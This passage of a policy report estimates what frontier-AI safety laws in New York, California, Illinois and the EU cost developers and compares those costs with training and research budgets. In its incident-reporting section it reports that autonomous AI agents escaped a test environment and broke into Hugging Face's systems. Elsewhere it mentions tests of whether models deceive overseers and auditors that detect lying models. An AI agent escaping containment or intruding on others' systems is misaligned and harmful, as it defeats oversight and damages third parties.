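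Three months later, Rinehart (2025), *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act. The chatbots' estimates for a frontier developer range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about 2,080 hours per full-time employee, the first year would take the work of about half to one and a third employees. By then Rinehart described the March results more cautiously, as often similar to the official figures but with higher ongoing costs.

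The article gives no dollar amounts for RAISE, but multiplying the hours by the two wages from California's privacy assessment gives a rough cost estimate. The Commerce rule provides a comparison.

| Estimate | Hours per firm | At $56.40 an hour | At $100.61 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, official figure | 333 | $18,800 | $33,500 |
| RAISE, first year, low | 1,070 | $60,300 | $107,700 |
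| RAISE, first year, high | 2,810 | $158,500 | $282,700 |
| RAISE, later years, low | 280 | $15,800 | $28,200 |
| RAISE, later years, high | 1,600 | $90,200 | $161,000 |

These prices are almost certainly too low for the hours they cover. Wages leave out benefits, office space and management time, and frontier developers pay their researchers far more than $100 an hour. If outside lawyers did all the work at $1,000 an hour, the first year would cost between $1.1 million and $2.8 million. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the choice of hourly rate can change the total more than the difference between the lowest and highest estimates of hours.

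The hours were also estimated for an earlier version of the bill. Rinehart was writing on 11 June 2025, when the bill was still in committee, and described third-party audits and fines of 5% to 15% of computing costs. The amended law has no audit requirement, and its fines are fixed sums. Dropping the audits should lower the hours, but the amendments also added ownership disclosures and the levy. In the example where five developers split $2 million, each would owe a levy of $400,000, which is more than any amount in the table.

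A bigger problem is that nobody has checked the chatbots' answers against real hours. Rinehart compared them with official estimates, which are unreliable by Rinehart's own account. Claude estimated 1,140 hours where the Commerce Department estimated 333, so at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the comparison. Nor can we conclude from it that agencies systematically underestimate costs, especially since the federal auditors found large errors in both directions.

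Rinehart cites the 2024 study by Park and colleagues that inspired the method. Those researchers gave language models interviews with 1,052 real people and measured how well the resulting simulations matched each person's attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart gave the chatbots a job title and a legal text, but no interviews or timesheets from real compliance officers. The accuracy of the earlier simulations is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy of Rinehart's simulated officers.

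A fair test would ask the models to estimate the hours needed to comply with a rule that companies already follow, without showing them the answer, and compare the results with company records. Models newer than those of early 2025 might read a statute more carefully, but they would still need evidence of how long the work takes. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and sensibly offers the chatbots' answers as a gut check. Their answers suggest that the paperwork could take about one employee's time, but they do not cover substantive costs, such as safety tests and stronger security.

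## What does each duty cost in practice, and how much would firms spend anyway?

Frontier developers do not publish their compliance spending, so estimating a duty's cost means adding up the costs of staff time, computing power and outside contracts.

This section assumes that an hour of work costs $100 in the low cases and $500 in the high cases. The low rate is close to the lawyers' wage in California's privacy assessment, and the high rate allows for benefits, senior researchers' pay and some outside lawyers. At 2,080 hours a year, one employee costs $208,000 or $1.04 million. The example company is a large frontier developer that must comply with all four laws and releases two frontier models a year.

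### Documentation and published frameworks

A safety framework applies to the whole company, so a developer writes it once and then updates it. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document generated with the chatbot Claude, estimates that the first version takes 400 to 600 hours, about a fifth of the 2,100 to 2,800 hours it estimates for first-year compliance with the whole bill. On that estimate, the framework alone would cost $40,000 to $300,000.

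Rinehart got estimates from the chatbots of 280 to 2,810 hours for the framework and all other New York filings together, which give a low case of $28,000 a year and a high case of $1.4 million. The high figure dates from before New York dropped audits from the bill.

Illinois adds some smaller tasks. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If the updates take five hours a month and each summary takes 20, this work takes 140 hours a year and costs $14,000 to $70,000 at $100 to $500 an hour. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish and justify the change within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

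Other documents describe a single model, so their cost rises with the number of releases. The EU's 2021 study estimated that documentation and user information would cost about €8,000 for one AI system. Roughly $10,000 can serve as the low case, but it seems too low for a frontier model, because the facts about its data, training and tests are spread across many teams.

The high case depends on how much the developer has to argue that a model is safe, as well as describe it. Companies in the nuclear and aviation industries often write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A framework sets out a company's general plan, while a safety case has to show why following that plan makes a particular system safe. The four laws do not ask for a safety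 case by name, but a developer that has to justify a release to the EU's AI Office may end up writing something close to one. If this takes 1,000 hours, or half a year of one person's work, documenting each model costs $500,000 at the high rate.

Good records make these duties cheaper to meet. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosing how it acquires training data, because the company named only broad categories such as public internet text and data from partners. A developer can mostly fill in the EU's template for summarizing training data from logs kept during training, but without those logs it must reconstruct its sources.

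### Model evaluations

To evaluate a model, a developer gives it tasks and scores the results. To test for dangerous abilities, the developer might tell the model to break into a practice network or plan laboratory work. The computing cost is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of attempts at each, the number of model versions tested, and the price of one attempt.

That last price has become easier to find. Late in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Willison (2026). On a June 2026 benchmark of long office tasks, the strongest model used about $31 of computing per task, according to Arize, which sells AI monitoring software. The model got 3% of the tasks entirely right, so each fully correct result cost about $1,000. An evaluator pays for every attempt and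 learns from the failures too, so $31 is the more useful price.

Running 500 such tasks five times each would cost $77,500. A more demanding developer might spend $1.55 million to run 1,000 tasks ten times on each of five versions of the model, such as versions with and without safeguards. Simpler tests cost much less. An article reposted by traeai describes an independent reproduction of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of tests for AI agents, that cost $46,000 for 242 complete runs, or about $190 each. The cost of one run varied about ten-thousandfold between tasks.

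These are customers' prices. A developer can run its own model for less, although the chips it uses could have served paying customers. The cost may not fall much over time, even though *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the price of a fixed level of performance drops between ninefold and 900-fold a year. The laws apply to each new model, and new models often perform better by using more tokens to reason.

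Staff probably cost more than computing power. Someone has to design the tasks, get the model to perform at its best, and work out whether it failed because it lacks the ability or because the test was faulty. Five people working for four weeks would cost $80,000 at the low rate of $4,000 per person per week. Twenty people working for 12 weeks would cost $4.8 million at the high rate of $20,000. Neither figure comes from a developer's records, and knowing the actual headcount would improve these estimates most.

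Some risks call for studies with people. For example, researchers can test whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology by comparing people who use it with people who have only the internet. We found no public price for such a study under a frontier law. Paying 100 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours comes to $200,000, and laboratory space, supervision and safety checks might bring the total to $1 million. In the low case, the developer relies on automated tests or an earlier study and spends nothing on a new one.

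Developers also bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

The nonprofit METR, one of the best-known evaluators, takes no payment from developers for its assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but its budget gives some idea of the cost. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of METR's main areas of work, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR then assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together over one month. Dividing $5 million by four gives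 $1.25 million per company, which probably overstates the cost of one assessment because the $5 million was a funding request for a whole year and METR ran another exercise that autumn.

The evaluations for one model therefore cost about $160,000 in the low case, with no human study or outside evaluator. The high case includes both and costs $8.6 million.

### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models and the infrastructure that holds them. California and New York let large developers choose their own level of protection, so two companies could both comply while spending very different amounts.

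Security is usually rated on a scale from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and SL5 should withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. *Security*, another FAR.AI talk, estimated that most frontier developers had almost finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. Companies do not disclose their level, so this is one expert's impression.

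There is no public estimate of what it costs to move up a security level. Reaching the top level, SL5, may involve buildings and hardware that a company has to plan years ahead. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which suggests that a single company's compliance budget would not capture the cost.

People also disagree about how much security slows research. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes people who think that protecting AI systems from sophisticated states is either impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts that defenders face attackers with enormous resources. The Stuxnet cyberattack, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reportedly cost around $1 billion. But he thinks model weights are a good target for protection. The weights are a few large files,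 so a company can lock them down with less disruption than locking down all its research.

An illustrative low case is five extra security staff at $208,000 each, or about $1 million a year. A high case might be 50 staff at $1.04 million each, or $52 million a year. If access controls also take up 2% of the time of 1,000 researchers, about ten minutes a day each, the company loses the work of 20 people, worth another $20.8 million. That brings the high case to $72.8 million, excluding hardware and buildings.

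A developer would pay for much of this security without a law, since its model weights are among its most valuable assets. It has less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. If criminals stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, the developer would bear only part of the damage. Any extra security a law brings about is likely to reflect the difference between the developer's losses and the total damage, which nobody has measured.

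### Incident reporting

Incident reporting costs developers little when few incidents must be reported. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), even this did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. A developer may file no reports in a normal year, so the low-case cost is $4,000, for 40 hours spent maintaining a reporting procedure.

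Deciding whether an incident qualifies for reporting can take longer than filling in the form. If a company screens 50 possible incidents a year at four hours each and reports two at 100 hours each, it spends 400 hours, or $200,000 at the high rate.

To meet New York's 72-hour deadline, a company also needs someone to notice incidents on weekends. Companies with a round-the-clock security team already have this coverage, but others would have to staff all 8,760 hours in the year, which takes more than four employees and costs $876,000 even at $100 an hour. That brings the high case for reporting to about $1.1 million, most of which would pay for a response team that a careful company would want anyway.

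Investigations can add to these costs. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach. At eight hours a day and $500 an hour each, their time would be worth $72,000. They worked through only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, so a fuller inquiry would have cost more.

### Independent audits

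There is no public estimate of what an Illinois audit will cost. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The price will depend mostly on how much the auditor has to check, and law firms describe the task differently. Skadden describes an audit of the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an audit of the risks of models and the measures against them. An auditor can compare a framework with company records in weeks, but repeating the company's safety tests could take months.

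Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no generally accepted set of detailed criteria, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes four levels of assurance instead. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, with limited inside information. The second takes at least several months and adds interviews, internal documents and a review of the company as a whole. The third would last for years and the fourth would aim to catch a company actively deceiving its auditors, but neither is feasible yet.

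In the low case, three auditors working for four weeks at $500 an hour would bill $240,000. Both cases use this rate because outside auditors charge more than an employee's wage. The low case would cover a light version of the first level.

A better idea of the high case comes from embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as an employee. Companies began to announce them in late 2026. Anthropic gave a METR team such access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Six people working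 full-time for a year at $500 an hour would cost $6.2 million. An annual audit need not take that long, so this is a reasonable high case.

The developer's own staff also have to spend time on an assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect confidential information that could help other developers. Someone at Anthropic had to read the draft and decide what to remove. Illinois requires only a high-level public summary, which should need less of this work.

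Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That minimum averages $200 million a year each, or 40 times the amount METR sought for a year of risk assessment. No law required the partnership, and the money is for building up a new line of work that also includes testing models and safeguards, so the figure is not a sound estimate of the price of an Illinois audit.

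The partnership shows how hard it may be to find an independent auditor. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and regulators may have to decide whether a commercial relationship like this counts. The trade group CCIA has argued that no credible industry of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to the compliance blog Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). If only a few firms qualify by 2028, they will be able to charge more.

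More access could make some audits cheaper. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. The networks that checked language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters for lies had at most 30,000 parameters and used no more than 3,000 queries per model, so computing power was a trivial expense. In that test, access to the model's internal calculations mattered much more. Access was decisive in a separate test of whether a developer had swapped a small model's real answers for others. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access did in measuring unequal treatment of two groups. A developer that refuses access may therefore be able to compensate by paying for more testing in some audits, but not all.

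### Delay to a release

None of the four laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. A developer that prepares its tests and documents during training may lose no time, so the low case for delay is zero.

For the high case, a four-week delay is plausible, about as long as METR's first assessment of four companies or a short audit. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million more in gross profit each week than the old one, so the delay postpones $80 million. If a quarter of that goes permanently to competitors, the developer loses $20 million, and waiting four weeks for the other $60 million costs about $500,000 at 10% annual interest. The delay therefore costs about $20.5 million for one model, more than twice the high-case cost of evaluating it. The weekly profit and the share lost are both invented, because no developer has published either figure for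 a delay caused by these laws.

The share lost depends on whether competitors have to wait too. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, argues that companies feel pressure to skip safety steps when their competitors do. If a law delays them all by the same four weeks, customers can't switch to a competitor that releases sooner, so each company loses less. A company can still lose customers to rivals the law doesn't cover, or if its tests take longer than everyone else's.

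A delay may also affect only one market. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe and delays a model only there would lose about a fifth as much as it would from a worldwide delay.

### What developers already do

Supporters of the laws say they add little cost because developers already do most of the work. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers voluntarily signed the EU's Code of Practice. On 21 August 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Bores, argued in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that these signatures disproved the claim that the most advanced developers could not follow such rules.

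The signatures are good evidence that the duties are feasible. They are weaker evidence about cost, because a developer that refused to sign would still have had to comply with the AI Act in some other way. Much of the spending on the code is therefore a cost of European law. It makes sense to leave it out of New York's incremental cost, since developers were already paying it, but it belongs in a total for all four laws.

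Work that developers did before any frontier law applied is better evidence of what they would do without one. Buhl and colleagues report that by 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and four had done so. Testing is common. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models), or about seven per card. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal. The count includes only models with a published card, so it overstates how much the average developer tests.

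Bores has made two arguments that are in tension. In a passage that Rinehart quotes, he wrote that the RAISE Act "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing. But he also told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that companies had broken the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House by neglecting safety checks and releasing models without safety cards. The less of this work companies already do, the more a law would change their behavior and the more it would cost them. Both arguments can be true, because companies differ and the same company may do less safety work when it is racing to release a model. A law that mainly stops developers from backsliding could cost a developer very little until it wants to skip some of that work.

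Some companies may also do voluntary work partly to prepare for regulation or to head it off. Anthropic gave METR access 15 months before Illinois's audit duty begins, and it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If expected laws prompted some of this work, treating everything companies do before the legal deadline as voluntary would understate what the laws cost.

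Opponents reply that a practice becomes more expensive once the law requires it. Rinehart objected that the RAISE bill would require five years of record-keeping and would make developers show that releasing a model was reasonable even after it had passed an audit. Rinehart also warned that rigid rules focused on the model itself could lead developers to spend money in the wrong place, because they increasingly rely on filters, human oversight and monitoring around the model.

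The rigidity argument is weaker against New York's current law, because developers write their own frameworks and can revise them. The liability argument is stronger, because a false statement or a broken promise could cost a company up to $1 million in New York, while being vague or late in a voluntary document doesn't break the law. If outside lawyers charging $1,000 an hour spend 20 hours on each of ten public documents a year, the review costs $200,000. The lawyers may also advise the company to promise less, which would save money on tests and security but make the framework less useful.

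### Low and high totals

A developer with an established safety team already pays for evaluations, security and an incident response team. If the laws do not change how it uses them, its new costs are documentation, filings, some extra reporting, audits and New York's levy. For the example company, these total $0.5 million to $9.3 million a year, even if it would have written none of the documents voluntarily.

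A company without such a team has to pay for everything, and it would need to recruit evaluators and security specialists before its next release. Its costs come to between $0.8 million and $27 million a year, excluding security and delay. Including those two items, which have the least evidence behind them, raises the high estimate to $141 million, and they make up about four-fifths of that total.

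Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. The levy figures are based on the earlier example, in which five or ten developers share a $2 million budget. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, the yearly totals are lower by the cost of the audit.

| Item | Low | High | New cost for a developer with an established safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, per model | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01–0.5 |
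| Evaluations, per model | 0.16 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Delay, per model | 0 | 20.5 | 0 |
| Framework, filings and whistleblower channel, per year | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.04–1.5 |
| Incident reporting, per year | 0.004 | 1.1 | 0.004–0.2 |
| Independent audit, per year | 0.24 | 6.2 | 0.24–6.2 |
| New York levy, per year | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Security, per year | 1.0 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Total per year with two models, without security and delay | 0.8 | 27 | 0.5–9.3 |
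| Total per year with two models, all items | 1.9 | 141 | 0.5–9.3 |
| Total per model, all items (half the yearly total) | 0.9 | 71 | 0.3–4.7 |

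## How large are compliance costs beside a training budget?

The estimates above put the cost of complying with all four laws at between $0.5 million and $141 million a year for a large frontier developer. Whether that is a lot depends on what the developer spends on its models. Estimates of that spending for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million because some count only the last stage of training and others count the full purchase price of the chips.

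### The Future Society's estimate

The most direct attempt at this comparison is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which the non-profit published in December 2023, while negotiators were settling the AI Act. The analysis divides the estimated cost of compliance for one model by the investment needed to build that model. The compliance costs below add up its separate estimates for internal evaluations, external evaluations and paperwork.

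| Training compute | Investment | Compliance cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations would require five extra staff for three months. Three of them, in operations and legal work, would each earn €200,000 a year, and two researchers would each earn €424,906, the highest salary it found in a job advertisement. That comes to about €362,500 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Larger models take longer to evaluate, so it allowed 4.2 months for GPT-4, at a cost of about €507,500.

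The Future Society estimated that an external evaluation would take ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day. With the developer's own staff time and €30,000 in fees, a one-month evaluation would cost about €92,000. The group also expected some models to fail and need a second evaluation, with a 10% chance of failure for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 75% for GPT-4 and 90% at 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 would therefore need 1.75 evaluations on average, costing €161,000. At 10^26 FLOP, each evaluation would take three months.

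The last item is a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society took this amount from the European Commission's 2021 figures for high-risk AI systems. About €330,000 of it is the one-off cost of setting up the quality management system, so a developer with several models would not pay it again for each one, and charging it to each one overstates the cost. But the estimate leaves out yearly maintenance.

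Most of these inputs are high estimates. The salaries are for San Francisco, and the five staff are in addition to the testers a developer already employs. The Future Society interviewed experts from leading AI companies and evaluation organisations, but nobody had complied with the rules yet, and it called its calculations back-of-the-envelope.

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which it took to be the heaviest version under negotiation and therefore an upper bound. The final Act dropped the draft's requirement that model developers have a quality management system, but added a requirement that they report serious incidents. The draft also required adequate cybersecurity, but the estimate includes no money for it. Because security is the largest item in the high case above, the estimate is not an upper bound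 on what the current law could cost.

The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules on models trained with 10^24 FLOP or more, so it had an interest in finding a low ratio of compliance costs to investment. It published its inputs, so readers can test other values. Doubling every compliance cost for GPT-4 would raise the ratio from 0.22% to about 0.45%. Changing what counts as investment affects the ratio much more.

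### What counts as the cost of GPT-4?

About 90% of the €457 million is hardware. The Future Society assumed OpenAI needed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, which comes to €289 million, and added €124 million for networking and other equipment. The rest is €41 million for staff, which is half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022, and less than €2 million for electricity.

The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips because it saw capital as the bottleneck for developers, and because cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out. That makes sense for judging who can afford to enter the market. It works less well for estimating the cost of a single model, because the chips can later train other models or serve customers, and the estimate ignored their remaining value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power and spending in AI, found in *Introducing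 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent it from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a more detailed cost model. Its figures are dated, but its method is still useful. For hardware, it counts only the value lost during the training run. Chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones appear, so a $100 million cluster used for a 90-day run loses about $8 million. With electricity included, GPT-4's final run, which produced the released model, cost $40 million.

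They also calculated that final training runs would cost about twice as much on average at public cloud prices. The $79 million estimate for GPT-4 in Visual Capitalist's *Charted* comes from the 2025 AI Index, which uses the cloud method. Developers often negotiate better terms, so public cloud prices probably overstate what they pay.

The hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was $90 million, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning as well as the final training run. Across the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the full development cost, and researchers' and engineers' pay made up most of the rest. At those shares, GPT-4 would have cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop.

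The Future Society estimates the compliance cost for GPT-4 at about $1.1 million, using the exchange rate of the time. The table compares it with each of these amounts.

| What the figure for GPT-4 counts | Amount | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: lost hardware value and electricity | $40 million | 2.8% |
| Final run at cloud prices | $79 million | 1.4% |
| Full development, including experiments and staff | $140–190 million | 0.6–0.8% |
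| The Future Society: hardware bought outright, a year of staff, electricity | €457 million | 0.22% |
| Hardware bought outright, from Cottier and colleagues | $800 million | 0.14% |

The full development cost is the fairest comparison for a single model, because it includes everything the developer used up in making the model and excludes the chips' remaining value. Compliance costs are about three times the share that The Future Society reported, but still less than 1% of the full development cost.

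### What training costs in 2026

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Actual growth seems to have been somewhat slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. That suggests the run costs about $400 million and that the highest cost has doubled every year since GPT-4.

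Estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, are similar. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also puts 2026 training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Some of its figures come from a consultancy, which makes them weaker evidence than company accounts. A figure of $400 million is reasonable for one of the largest runs, but the cost of a particular model could be several times higher or lower.

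A run that only just reaches a legal threshold is much cheaper. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run from its computation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their main example is the Nvidia H800, which has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. They assume the main stage of training runs at 15% to 35% of that speed. At 25% of top speed and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million, while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $225 million.

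The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP requires an investment of €234 million, and that compliance costs 0.42% of that. The same compliance cost would be 4.7% of a $22 million training run. As computing gets cheaper, this share will rise for any developer close to the European threshold, even if its compliance costs stay the same.

### Research spending and company accounts

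The final training run accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. They found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

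If a $22 million training run made up 9.6% to 22.6% of a developer's spending on R&D computing, that spending would total about $100 million to $230 million. The Future Society's compliance cost figure for a model at 10^25 FLOP would then be 0.5% to 1.1% of the R&D computing budget, compared with 4.7% of the cost of the run alone. The comparison is rough because the R&D budget may support several models.

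A developer that follows the leaders can learn from them what works, so it might need fewer experiments. Its final runs would then make up a larger share of its R&D computing. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax's share also depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and leaving that out lowers the share to about 12%.

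The largest developers now spend far more. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the company spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure for both research and serving customers, according to Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on documents the company filed before its stock market listing. Even if only a quarter of that went to research, it would be $4.7 billion, more than in all of 2025.

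OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 it divided its computing about evenly between R&D and serving customers. If it kept the same split, it would spend about $25 billion on computing for R&D in 2026.

### The ratio with updated compliance costs

The next table compares these budgets with the yearly compliance totals for a company that releases two frontier models a year, either with an established safety team or starting from scratch.

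| Yearly budget | Amount | Established safety team, new costs only ($0.5–9.3 million) | From scratch, without security and delay ($0.8–27 million) | From scratch, all items ($1.9–141 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two final runs at $400 million each | $0.8 billion | 0.06–1.2% | 0.1–3.4% | 0.2–18% |
| Anthropic's R&D computing, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.01–0.2% | 0.02–0.7% | 0.05–3.4% |
| OpenAI's R&D computing, 2026, if half the total | $25 billion | 0.002–0.04% | 0.003–0.1% | 0.008–0.6% |

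For a developer that already has a safety team, compliance is a small expense by any of these measures. It comes to at most 1.2% of the cost of the final training runs and 0.2% of a research budget like Anthropic's in 2025. Using The Future Society's approach with hardware counted at its purchase price would give almost the same percentage as using Anthropic's budget, because Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion.

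The 18% figure deserves much less weight. It combines the highest estimate for every duty with the narrowest definition of the budget, and about four-fifths of it comes from security and delay, the least certain items.

The percentages for final runs could still be too low for some companies, because few would spend $400 million on each of the two models they release in a year. If each run cost $100 million, a developer with an established team would pay between 0.25% and 4.7% of the cost of the two runs for compliance.

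Final runs also vary for reasons unrelated to a company's resources. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's R&D computing costs, however, were on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If compliance had cost the same for both models, it would have looked like a heavier burden for GPT-5 when measured against the final run, even though OpenAI had much more to spend. R&D spending is therefore a better basis for comparing companies or years.

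### Is the training budget the right comparison?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that organisations with more computing power tend to be better able to undergo regulatory scrutiny. Belfield expected compliance to be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development" but gave no figures. The estimates above support this for the largest developers. Belfield also assumed that governments would raise their thresholds over time, so that the rules would keep covering only a few of the largest systems. The European threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and companies smaller than Google can afford a $22 million training run.

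Comparing compliance costs with a training budget shows how much they add to the cost of a model, but not whether they would stop a company from building it. That depends on the profit the company expects. Suppose a developer spends $400 million on a model and faces compliance costs of $13.5 million, or 3.4% of that budget. If it expects $500 million in revenue, compliance would reduce its expected profit from $100 million to $86.5 million, and the project would still go ahead. If it expects only $410 million, the same costs would turn a $10 million profit into a $3.5 million loss.

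Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can keep paying every year. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so even a $141 million bill would be 0.4% of that, but it would have increased the company's $1.26 billion operating loss over the same period by 11%. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, puts that company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. The full $141 million would have been 1.1% of OpenAI's revenue.

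Revenue is a poor measure of what young companies can afford, because investors fund most of their spending. MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $314 million, according to Epoch AI. A compliance bill of $1.1 million, The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4, would have been 2% of that revenue but only 0.35% of that spending.

For such a company, cash in hand matters more, because it determines how long the company can keep making losses. The leading companies have plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But the company owes $69.8 billion under computing contracts and leases in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sacra. Paying that would still leave more than $60 billion, hundreds of times the highest compliance estimate, before counting any new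 revenue.

Staff may be a tighter constraint than money. Cottier and colleagues counted 284 contributors to GPT-4 and assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of their working time on it, which is equivalent to roughly 57 full-time workers. The Future Society's five evaluators would spend 4.2 months on such a model, or 1.75 years of work in total. If developing GPT-4 took the equivalent of 57 people a full year, that is 3% of the staff time, compared with 0.22% of the investment. The headcount is rough, but the gap is large because chips dominate the budget and compliance is mostly skilled work. Experienced evaluators are scarce, so even a rich developer that can't hire them quickly has to take researchers away from its next model.

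## Are the costs fixed, and do they therefore weigh more on small firms?

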